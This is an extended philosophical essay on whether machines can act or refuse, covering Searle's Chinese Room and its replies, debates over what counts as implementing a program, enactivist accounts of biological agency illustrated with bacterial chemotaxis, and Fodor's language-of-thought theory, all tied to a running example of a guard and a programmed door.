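Searle's claim that a program is not enough for a mind is compatible with machines thinking. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine with equivalent causal powers would think too. He rejected the idea that the right program would produce a mind in any machine that ran it, and he also rejected milder versions of that idea. When people say that an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", he explained, they are extending their own purposes to their tools. He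 understood some German, though poorly, but he held that the door and the computer understand nothing at all.

### Whether the room understands

The most common reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that the system couldn't understand it either, because it would be only a part of him.

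That doesn't follow. A pregnant woman can be awake while the child inside her is asleep. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde to make a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). In his version, the man is Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out is Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thought Jekyll might, if he met certain other conditions for understanding.

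Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question. The only reason to believe in a second, Chinese-speaking mind is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are sufficient for understanding. He was right, and the systems reply doesn't establish that anything in the room understands Chinese. But Searle offered the room as a case in which there is clearly no understanding, and the man's ignorance of Chinese cannot show this, because a system can understand a language that its parts don't, as Searle understood English although no single neuron in his head did.

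Searle's better point is that the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that hamburgers would affect its symbols. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols. This answer again describes how things look to the man, and it leaves open whether a connection with hamburgers could give the symbols a meaning in the larger system. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske later argued, in different ways, that it could.

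### Dietrich on content in computation

Step 1 can also be disputed. Dietrich (1989), in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, argues that nobody can understand a computer as a machine that handles symbols without regard to what they mean, although most philosophers, including some who reject Searle's conclusion, describe computers this way.

Suppose an unfamiliar calculator gives 4 for "2 2 +", 7 for "1 2 3 4 +" and 10 for "1 2 + 3 + 4 +". A good explanation is that it keeps numbers in a pile, and that the plus key takes the top two, adds them and puts the sum back. Anyone who explains it this way is treating electrical states as standing for numbers. Without an interpretation like this, we could describe a series of voltages but couldn't say that the calculator was adding, or that it had made a mistake. Dietrich's example of a mistake is a telephone receiver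 that produces "goodbye" whenever the signal for "hello" comes down the line, which a purely physical description wouldn't show to be an error.

This part of the argument suits Searle rather well. If the person explaining the calculator has to supply the meaning, the meaning is derived.

Dietrich therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on our understanding. To work out the expression (+ x 1), a computer running the programming language Lisp has to look up what x stands for, which may be the expression 6. He concludes that x has a meaning for the machine as well as for us, although for the machine it means only the expression 6, not the number six. The man in the Chinese Room could follow a rule of this sort too, such as replacing a certain character with whatever he finds on card nine. He would be treating one character as standing for another, but this wouldn't help him understand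 which characters refer to hamburgers.

Symbols in a program can refer to one another, which the phrase "formal symbol manipulation" obscures. These references aren't enough for the system to refuse an order. Door (c) may store the word "captain" as the value of a variable for whoever gave the order, but the captain, the law and the door are all outside the program. Dietrich grants that computers may not be "understanders" and claims only that they aren't purely formal.

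### Symbols in the eye of the beholder

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle had assumed that a computer contains symbols, even if it doesn't understand them. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) rejected that assumption. He argued that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass, charge or voltage. An engineer may decide to treat 4 volts as one symbol and 7 volts as another, but could equally well use water pressure. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, but they all have to mix fuel with air, whereas a computer needs only parts to which someone can assign 0s and 1s.

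Searle compared computers with chairs. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for people who sat on them. In the same way, he thought, a process is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one. He had argued earlier that meaning is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

Searle also concluded that if the 0s and 1s exist only in an observer's interpretation, they cannot cause anything. An implemented program then has only the causal powers of the material that implements it.

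Searle was writing about brains, but his argument applies directly to door (c). On his view, the door stayed shut because a transistor blocked the current to the motor that draws the bolt. The engineer who programmed the door may say it stayed shut because an order arrived and no authorisation followed, but for Searle "order pending" is merely the engineer's name for a voltage. The usual objection to programs is that they cause things without acting, whereas Searle's argument implies that the program has no effects at all.

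Searle saw that denying programs causal power of their own conflicts with the way people talk. A computer user may say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. Searle compared this with explaining that a novel opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. The title identifies a pattern and points back to an author who intended it, but it isn't a further cause alongside the ink.

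Searle thought that people who follow rules are different. In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), he gives the example of a driver in Britain who follows the rule "Drive on the left". The content of the rule is one of the causes of his driving. The rule also sets a standard he can meet or miss, he chooses whether to obey it, and he will swerve around a pothole if he has to. A guard who keeps the door shut at night follows a rule in the same way, and he would open the door in a fire. The engineer could program door (c) to open in a fire too, but Searle would credit that judgement to the engineer.

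### Does a wall run every program?

If anyone can assign symbols to anything, computation seems to be everywhere. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He gave no proof, but Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who had done most to make functionalism popular, had offered one in *Representation and Reality* (1988).

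A stone can be described as running the same program as a machine that does nothing but alternate between two states, A and B. The stone is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly, so its conditions during seven successive minutes can be labeled s1 to s7. If "A" means "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and "B" means "s2 or s4 or s6", the stone goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine does. A mapping like this exists for any machine of this kind, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, a stone would have a mind.

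David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, replied that Putnam had matched one run of the machine, not the machine itself. The difference shows if we give the machine a button. Each press switches the machine to its other state, and without a press it stays as it is, but nothing connects the button to the stone.

| | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
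| Machine, with a press every minute from 12:01 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Stone, under the mapping | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Machine, if nobody had pressed at 12:03 | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Stone, if nobody had pressed at 12:03 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The first two rows agree because someone made the mapping after seeing what happened. The last two show that the stone would have carried on regardless. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues that a physical system implements a program only if it would make the right transition from every state on every input, including those that never came up. The circuit in door (c) passes this test. If the authorisation had come after the order, the door would have opened.

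Chalmers found that the condition needs strengthening. A stone with a clock and a dial attached would implement every machine that takes no input, and he concluded that such machines are far too simple to model a mind. Adding inputs helps but doesn't solve the problem. If a program tests whether numbers are prime but prints 0 whatever it finds, a device that always prints 0 would count as running it, provided the device also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs. Chalmers therefore required that a system's states have separate parts, and that each part change in the way the program specifies, depending on the others. A sham implementation with three parts could meet this requirement only by tripling in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No wall is anything like this, though Chalmers admitted that such a system is still logically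 possible and that he had no exact condition to exclude it.

Bishop (2002) replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, any open system goes through the same series of states as a given run of a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Bishop doesn't think that transitions which never happened can make the difference. His worry is a serious one about consciousness, because it is strange to suppose that cutting a wire which carries no current at the moment could change what someone feels now. But the worry isn't serious for agency, because whether a system acted depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened from nerves, failed to act partly because his fingers would have slipped whatever he had noticed.

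### What remains of the argument from syntax

Searle expected such a reply. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that this wouldn't help, because a process would still need an observer to count as a computation. He also accepted that we might discover in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a running program. The functionalist needs little more than this. A fallen log that nobody has sat on may not be a chair, but it would still bear a person's weight. Likewise, the circuit in door (c) is arranged so that an order without an authorisation doesn't move the bolt, whether or not anyone calls the arrangement a program.

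Goel (1992), in *Are Computational Explanations Vacuous?*, reaches a similar position, though he agrees with Searle that people assign syntax. He requires that the properties we use to sort physical states into symbols also cause the next state. Without this requirement, the craters on the moon at one moment, a meteor shower on Neptune at the next, and then the food on someone's plate would count as a computation. His claim about meaning is only that observers can assign contents to a computer's states and read them off again in a systematic way.

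Some observer-relativity remains. Suppose door (c) contains a component whose output voltage is high only when both its input voltages are high. If we read "high" as true, the component computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are true. If we read "high" as false, it computes OR, since its output is false only when both inputs are false. Nothing inside the component favours either reading. The philosopher of computation Oron Shagrir argues that existing accounts of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex programs at once, so it might have several minds if running the right program were enough for a mind. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out a system's reasons from its circuits. But the circuit's effects don't depend on us, because the motor draws the bolt when the voltage is high, whichever reading we choose.

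Searle's later examples also weaken his claim about causes. He grants that a rise in American interest rates can push up the dollar, although interest rates and dollars exist only relative to people. The explanation works because the people who treat certain things as money are part of the economy. He denied that a theory of the brain could work this way, since it would need a little person in the head to interpret the symbols, but door (c) has real programmers and users. He also insisted that a driver's rule is a genuine cause even though neurons realise it, so a program cannot lack effects merely because something at a lower level realises it. He needed the further claim that the program exists only for an observer, and Chalmers's test undermines that claim for the causal pattern, which is the part that matters here. It is still unclear whether any high-level state is a cause when the physics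 beneath it seems enough to produce the effect, but that puzzle arises for the guard as much as for the door.

### The connection principle

Searle had another reason for thinking that a computer's states mean nothing to it. He held that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or is the kind of state that could become conscious. He called this the connection principle.

He defends it by appealing to how precise our thoughts are. Because British cars have the steering wheel on the right, the rules "Drive on the left" and "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" produce the same driving. Searle says he follows the first rule, not the second. Something has to make this true, and he thought that neither outward behaviour nor neurons, described simply as neurons, could. But he could bring the rule to mind in one form and not the other. On this view, a state that could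 never become conscious has no definite content of its own.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because the two rules require different behaviour in a French car. A driver following the rule about the left would stay on the left, while a driver following the rule about the steering wheel would move to the right. We can therefore distinguish the rules by what the drivers would do in other cars, without appealing to consciousness. Searle could look for a pair of rules that no possible behaviour would distinguish, but it isn't clear why a reason for acting would need to be that precise. The guard's reason for refusing can be that the order is unlawful even if nothing settles exactly what he means by "unlawful".

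Philosophers who think that something can be an agent without being conscious cannot rely on the practised driver, because he could attend to his gear changes if he wished, and the connection principle requires only that a mental state could become conscious. They need an agent whose states could never become conscious, and a company may be one. It cuts its prices because it wants to drive out a rival and believes that the rival is short of cash, and few people suppose that the company feels anything. Searle could answer that its wants and beliefs derive from those of its conscious managers. That answer would not apply to a machine that pursued goals of its own without being conscious, but he would deny that the machine's goals were its own. The examples still show that someone can describe an agent in detail without mentioning consciousness, so the connection principle needs an argument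 that the steering wheel example doesn't provide.

The Chinese Room therefore holds up better, though because of step 3 rather than the man in the room. None of the replies shows that form alone can determine what a symbol is about. This refutes the claim that door (c) has a reason for staying shut simply because its table has the right shape. It doesn't refute arguments based on what the symbols do once the machine is running, or on how they came to be connected with orders, officers and laws, because none of that is in the table.

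## The biological case that only self-maintaining systems act

Searle allowed that a machine with the right causal powers could think, but he never specified those powers. Some biologists and philosophers offer an answer for acting, holding that a system acts only if what it does helps keep it in existence. On this view, a bacterium has a better claim to agency than any program. The program in door (c), for example, does nothing to keep itself going. It runs for as long as someone supplies electricity, and opening the door to the wrong person does it no harm.

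### Systems that make themselves

The idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who asked in the early 1970s what distinguishes living things from everything else. They answered that a living system continuously produces the parts and the boundary that keep it in existence, and they called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A cell's enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, help build its membrane and more enzymes. The membrane holds the enzymes together and lets food in. If either fails, the other soon fails too. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and has to be built by someone else.

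Enactivists, who think minds arise from a living body's interactions with its surroundings, built on this work. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency belongs to this tradition, and self-production is the reason they read their three conditions so strictly.

An agent must be an individual. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell needs no such observer because its own processes determine what belongs to it. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Sunlight keeps an alga alive but isn't part of it, because the sun doesn't depend on the alga.

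An agent must also be the source of what it does, which is harder to pin down. Energy won't serve as the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will the path of the movement, because a man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

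dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q, and the change takes place during a limited time.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since system and environment each influence the other. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions of that influence. The diver moves from solid ground into free fall by moving his legs a little. Gravity causes nearly all of his motion afterwards, but he brought about the change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, so this part of the definition excludes rather little. The door program, for example, also changes the conditions under which people outside can affect the room, by drawing the bolt or leaving it in place.

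Finally, the system must regulate its activity by a norm of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but an agent can do well or badly. The paper's own examples show how the conditions come apart:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
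| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, the bacterium runs forward in a nearly straight line, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing in a roughly random direction. It cannot aim, but it compares the present concentration of an attractant with that of a moment ago and keeps running if the concentration is rising.

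Suppose, for simplicity, that a bacterium can face only up or down a sugar gradient and swims 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last two seconds when the sugar is increasing and one second when it isn't. Half the runs go each way, so an average pair takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 20 micrometres in three seconds. It reaches the sugar without any record of its position. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the gradient is spatial only for us, while the bacterium detects only a succession of stronger and weaker intensities.

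A bacterium seems to act to keep itself going when it swims towards sugar, because the sugar feeds the metabolism that maintains its flagella. But in 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Some mutants no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still metabolise them. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010), most biologists concluded that metabolism builds the swimming equipment but doesn't guide it. Such a bacterium could keep swimming towards something useless while it starved.

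That is awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which requires the regulation to come from the system as a whole and rules out a separate controller that applies a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. Adler's bacterium seems to have such a controller. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat reflexes, which help an organism but operate independently of the rest of it.

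Later findings partly support the example. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells swimming towards that attractant but not towards others. Experimenters have also seen *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, although Adler reported that it ignored glycerol. Egbert and colleagues then simulated one of the simplest possible metabolisms, a catalyst that turns matter and energy into more of itself and decays without fresh supplies. A simulated bacterium is more likely to tumble the more catalyst it contains, so it stays where it is when well fed and moves on when hungry, even though it has no sensor for food. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites evidence that real *E. coli* use both metabolism-based and metabolism-independent control, and finds in a model that basic forms of either can fail to prolong survival in some situations.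 So if the definition is right, two bacteria may swim up the same gradient in the same way while only one of them acts.

### Whether staying alive provides a norm

An organism has to keep working to exist, whereas a stone lasts if nothing disturbs it. The philosopher Hans Jonas concluded that existing is the goal of an organism's metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues take from him the idea that there is something an organism ought to do, whatever it actually does, and that it ought to do this for itself and not for an observer. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends this account from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human autonomy, and holds that for agents, norms take the place of laws.

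The difficulty is getting from "must do this to continue" to "ought to do this". A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs. If it didn't, it would go out, but nobody thinks a flame that goes out has made a mistake. Enactivists answer that a flame does not make its own wick, while a cell uses energy to build the structures that channel its energy. This is a real difference in how the two persist, but it doesn't explain why either of them ought to persist.

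Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, had identified a related problem in 2005. Self-production alone is all or nothing, since a cell either maintains its organisation or dies, so it cannot explain how a cell could do better or worse while alive. He therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and correct it. A bacterium with this capacity can be in trouble and do something about it, which is much closer to having a goal. But a thermostat also detects and corrects deviations. The bacterium differs in that the deviations threaten its own survival, and the argument has to rest on that difference.

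Self-maintenance also supplies too many norms. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits, as well as metabolisms, can be self-sustaining. Smoking is an example, since each cigarette makes the next more likely. On this view, the smoker's body and her habit each have a norm, and the norms conflict. If she throws her cigarettes away, we say she has resisted the habit. But self-maintenance doesn't explain why the norm she acted on was hers and the habit's wasn't.

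In other cases, survival is the wrong norm. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, yet its sting is one of the clearest examples of an animal defending something. Biologists explain such sacrifices by the benefit to relatives. That explains well why bees sting, but it means the norm belongs to the lineage rather than to the bee.

### Having something to lose

Despite these difficulties, the biological view captures something important about resistance. A force can be bad for a living thing, so opposing it can be good for that thing. Microbiologists speak of bacteria resisting antibiotics, and the phrase covers two different cases. Some bacteria survive streptomycin because a mutation has altered the part of the cell that the drug would bind to. The drug cannot bind, so these bacteria resist it much as the jammed door resists the officer. When tetracycline enters the cell, however,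 some strains of *E. coli* make more of a pump that expels it, so they are doing something about a threat to themselves.

Even the bacterium in the second case has only part of what the guard has, because the drug makes no demand and the bacterium couldn't understand one. Its chemistry supplies at most a ground for opposition. The guard's ground is also of a different kind, because he might be safer if he obeyed. To explain his refusal, an enactivist has to say that he is maintaining some larger identity, such as his life as an honest officer. Self-maintenance then means something much looser than rebuilding a membrane.

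*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that something that can neither die nor be harmed has no reason to do anything. But a guard who couldn't be killed or injured would still seem to have an excellent reason to keep a door shut against a mob if the prisoner behind it would otherwise die. Such a guard might never have come to care about prisoners, and perhaps all caring began with creatures that could die. That would explain where reasons came from, but it wouldn't show that every reason has to concern the survival of the one who acts on it.

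### Jaeger's three contrasts

The biologist Johannes Jaeger draws on this tradition to make a general argument against artificial agents. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) contrasts organisms with algorithms in three respects.

Organisms manufacture themselves. Staying alive is a goal nobody gave them, whereas an algorithm's target comes from the people who built or trained it. An organism can act on its own behalf, and Jaeger adds that it can also refuse to act.

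In organisms, the symbolic and the physical are also inseparable. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has something like software, because groups of three "letters" in its DNA stand for the amino acids that make up proteins. But the enzymes that read the DNA are made by reading it, as if a computer's tape had to produce the head that reads it. A newly made protein must also fold into shape before it works, which requires chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and the DNA doesn't specify.

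Third, organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must first work out what the problem is. In a small world, such as a game of chess, all the possible moves and outcomes are defined in advance. Jaeger thinks an algorithm never leaves its small world, which consists of its code, its data and the machine it runs on.

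He concedes that computation can partly capture self-manufacture. Mathematicians have long known how to produce self-reproducing patterns on a computer, and some formal systems, whose operations rewrite their own rules, capture much of the circular organisation of a cell. But he objects that nobody builds present AI systems this way, and that a simulation would still be incomplete.

His second contrast accurately describes digital computers, but it is less absolute than he suggests. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided as the species the genome encoded. They needed a living cell to read the genome, as Jaeger would expect. It is unclear, though, why the separation should matter to agency. The program in door (c) could run on other hardware, but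 it is no less physical while it runs on this hardware and holds a bolt in place.

### Whether a rule can pick out what matters

The third contrast is the most ambitious, and Jaeger, Riedl and their co-authors, who include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh, develop it at length. What matters in a situation depends on who is in it. A paramecium has to drill through water as though it were syrup, while a porpoise in the same water hardly notices its thickness. A guard with a written order in front of him could attend to the paper, the weather or the officer's boots, and he notices that a signature is missing. The authors call this relevance realisation, and argue that it cannot be computation:

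1. To solve a problem by rule, a system needs a definite goal, a set of options and a set of features to consider.
2. The world doesn't supply these. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and the things that do matter have no common property by which a rule could find them.
3. A rule for selecting the features would need a set of candidates to search, a rule for selecting those would need another, and so on for ever.
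4. Organisms do select what matters, so they must do it in some way that isn't entirely rule-governed.
5. Agency depends on this ability, so agency is not at bottom computational.

The regress in step 3 stops, however, if a system begins with sensitivities that it never had to select, as the bacterium does. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe its swimming as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility and no awareness. It responds to sugar because ancestors that did so left descendants, and it doesn't first survey the world for things worth responding to. A machine can begin with sensitivities too, from its sensors or its training. Jaeger and colleagues reply that evolution itself isn't algorithmic, because it keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. Even if they are right, the evolution of its lineage determined what is relevant to the bacterium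 over millions of years, and the individual bacterium, which is supposed to be the agent, only inherits the result.

They also say that relevance realisation cannot be formalised because it is the process of formalising, of turning a vague problem into an exact one. This doesn't follow, because software can carry out a process that starts with something not yet formalised. For example, a drone with the right software can survey a hillside and produce a map.

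They support the argument by comparing it with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Similarly, they think, no algorithm will ever capture an organism completely. Even if they are right, a program can do something an organism does without capturing the whole organism, just as chess programs play and win without capturing everything about a human champion. They accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation, but argue that the mimicry falls short of the real thing because nothing is good or bad for a machine. This repeats the argument from precariousness, and the regress adds nothing to it.

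### Predictions and definitions

Jaeger's 2023 paper combines this conceptual claim with predictions that algorithms could not use common sense, deal with ambiguity or form new representations of what they know, and would continue to rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. These predictions have held up poorly. As of 2026, AI agents accept loosely worded requests, ask what unclear ones mean, find the relevant files among thousands and change their approach when it fails. They often do this on computers connected to the internet, without anyone approving each step.

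Jaeger can reply that all this is still mimicry, since an algorithm has no stake in what it does. That reply is consistent, but if no performance could show that a machine acts, then poor performance can't show that it doesn't, and the failures of earlier systems are not evidence for his view. His claim that action requires a self-maintaining system then depends on the arguments about norms.

### Robots, simulations and freezers

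Jaeger observes that a program can be stored, erased and reloaded indefinitely without affecting its performance, whereas life is precarious. Yet laboratories keep *E. coli* for years at minus 80 degrees Celsius, with its metabolism stopped, and it grows again after thawing. Neither a frozen bacterium nor a stored program does anything, but surviving such a pause doesn't rule out acting afterwards. The more important difference is that an active bacterium has to work to stay in existence, while a running program usually doesn't.

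A robot that guards the door and only recharges its battery and changes its own wheels probably fails the 2009 definition, because its frame and circuits would last for years unused and so don't depend on what it does. Suppose it also makes its circuits and motors from scrap, wears out quickly and looks for materials before it breaks down. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency, so they should count this robot as an agent. Jaeger would want it to build its hardware to suit its own goals. He doubts that flexible enough materials exist, but he gives no reason why an artificial system could never do this.

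In that case the agent would be the robot and not its program. A functionalist will find this strange. A second robot might run the same program, weigh the same considerations and turn away the same people, and differ only in that a mechanic maintains it instead of it maintaining itself. It is hard to see why that difference would turn a refusal into a mere obstruction. A patient on a ventilator can refuse further treatment even though machines and nurses keep him alive. The comparison is imperfect because the patient's cells still rebuild themselves, but they do so whether he refuses or consents, and they don't seem to be what makes the refusal his.

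Simulated metabolism is harder to classify. In the model by Egbert and colleagues, a simulated bacterium that runs out of food loses its catalyst, while the computer keeps running with a smaller number in its memory. One might say that nothing has really perished, since a simulated storm leaves the desk dry, but a simulation of adding two numbers does add them. Whether a simulated agent acts depends on whether acting is more like raining or more like adding, and biologists and functionalists disagree about that. Jaeger's own statement that life differs from other matter in its organisation, not its composition, somewhat supports the comparison with adding. His best answer is that the organisation includes physical work against decay, whereas the simulated catalyst decays only because a programmer wrote a line of code that makes it decay. If the simulated bacterium acts at all, it acts on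 simulated sugar, has no stake in our world, and does nothing that would amount to keeping a real door shut.

### Between tool and agent

Jaeger and colleagues draw a sharp line between living and non-living systems. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, also starts from biology but treats agency as a matter of degree, since someone who steals bread because his family is starving has less control over what he does than someone who steals it for fun. These examples concern only human control, so they don't by themselves show where machines would fall on the scale, but they make it less natural to expect a single boundary.

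Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place machines low on such a scale. A self-driving car chooses its route without anyone at the controls, which gives it a basic machine autonomy that a remote-controlled car lacks. They deny, partly on enactive grounds, that any current AI system has even basic agency, though they leave open that a future one might have it without being conscious. They compare AI systems with a bacterium, which they say continually adjusts to its surroundings while AI systems stay within rigid limits. But a language model is more flexible than a bacterium, since it can adapt its answers to a correction made a minute earlier, while a bacterium has a small repertoire fixed by evolution. If the bacterium is still the better candidate for agency, it must be because it maintains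 itself.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros keep to that criterion in *Transforming Agency* (2024) and apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. A model is not the product of its own activity, generates no norms of its own, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They call it a library that talks. But they don't regard it as an ordinary tool either, because it can help form people's intentions as they write with it, whereas a hammer only helps carry them out. They call the result "midtended" agency.

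Suppose the guard begins typing a reply to his officer, "I cannot open the door because", and the software suggests "the order is unsigned". He hadn't thought of that, but he sees that it is true and sends it. The reason is now his, because he would defend it, and would drop it if someone showed him the signature. The software supplied the words and perhaps the thought. But on Barandiaran and Almendros's account, it had no objection of its own to the order, and its suggestion became a refusal only when the guard adopted it.

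## Fodor and Dennett on how mechanical states can be beliefs and goals

Searle's argument left functionalists to explain how a state of a machine that handles symbols only by their form could be the belief that an order is unlawful, or the wish to uphold the law. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett both thought that a mechanical state could be a belief or a wish, but they disagreed for decades about how. Fodor looked for beliefs among the machine's working parts, while Dennett looked for them in the pattern of the whole machine's behavior.

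### Sentences in an inner code

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains that we can't account for reasoning by positing a homunculus, a little person inside the head who understands our thoughts and applies rules to them, because the homunculus's own thinking would also need explaining. A homunculus can seem necessary because whether a rule of reasoning applies to a thought depends on what the thought means.

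Logicians had already found a solution in rules that depend only on the shapes of sentences but never lead from truths to a falsehood. Suppose a machine keeps a list of sentences and follows one rule: if the list contains P and "if P then Q", add Q. Given "it is raining" and "if it is raining then the road is wet", the machine adds "the road is wet". Given "blip" and "if blip then blop", it would add "blop", since it only compares strings of letters. But if everything on the list is true, everything the machine adds will be true. Haugeland writes that if the machine handles the syntax correctly, "the semantics will take care of itself".

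In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in roughly this way, in an inner code that philosophers nicknamed Mentalese. To believe something is to have a sentence of the code stored where it works as a belief, and to desire something is to have one stored where it works as a desire. Actions need one more rule. If the desire store contains W, and the belief store contains a sentence consisting of A, "will" and W, do A. With English in place of Mentalese, the guard's refusal might go like this:

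| Line | Store | Sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief | The order is unsigned | His eyes |
| 2 | Belief | If the order is unsigned then the order is unlawful | Training |
| 3 | Belief | If the order is unlawful then keeping the door shut will uphold the law | Training |
| 4 | Desire | Uphold the law | Upbringing |
| 5 | Belief | The order is unlawful | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Belief | Keeping the door shut will uphold the law | Lines 5 and 3 |

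Lines 4 and 6 match the rule for action, so the door stays shut. The shapes of the sentences cause every step, yet the result is what their meanings would justify. According to Schweizer's *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, this picture is attractive because the same inner sentences can carry meaning, be what a computation operates on and exist physically as states of neurons, so they connect what someone thinks with what moves his body.

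Fodor's theory also fits the standard theory of action very well. If Davidson's Larry went to the barber for the haircut and not for the cream soda, then on Fodor's theory this is because mental sentences about the haircut, and not ones about the soda, took part in the process that caused him to go.

Fodor didn't think neural networks threatened his view. He and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a brain-like network might be the machinery that runs the code, but that we would learn nothing about thinking by describing the network unless we also found the representations in it.

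### Why the symbols mean what they do

The table shows how inner sentences could produce a refusal. It doesn't explain why the word "unlawful" in line 5 is about the law. Haugeland has an example that shows how far the workings of a system can help with this. A machine prints lines that look like rubbish, but one way of decoding its symbols turns them all into sums:

| Printed | Decoded |
|---|---|
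| =5=1÷ | 1+1=2 |
| 84-1×5= | 8−4=3+1 |
| 71÷92× | 9=27÷3 |

The machine uses fifteen symbols, and there are more than a trillion ways of assigning the usual fifteen meanings to them. Nearly all of them produce nonsense, so an assignment that makes every line true is a discovery. Such an assignment also lets us predict the machine's next symbol. If the machine prints "7401", which decodes as "9−6=", the next symbol should be "×", which stands for 3.

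So we cannot read just anything into a system, contrary to what some of Searle's remarks suggest. But more than one interpretation can fit well. The decoded sums are as true of coins as they are of weights in grams, and Schweizer points out that logicians have found unintended interpretations even of formal arithmetic. Our success in decoding the lines also does not show that they mean anything to the machine.

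Fodor knew he needed a separate theory of meaning, and he tried to base it on what causes symbols. Perhaps the guard's inner symbol means "officer" because officers cause it. But a postman may also cause it on a dark night, and we want to count that as the guard's mistake, not conclude that his symbol means "officer or badly lit postman". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor published his answer in 1987 and refined it in 1990. He proposed that postmen cause the symbol only because officers do. If officers stopped causing it, postmen would stop too, but officers would still cause it even if no postman ever did. This gives the right result, but we still need to know why the dependence runs in that direction. If the reason is that the guard takes the postman for an officer, the theory assumes the meaning it was supposed to explain.

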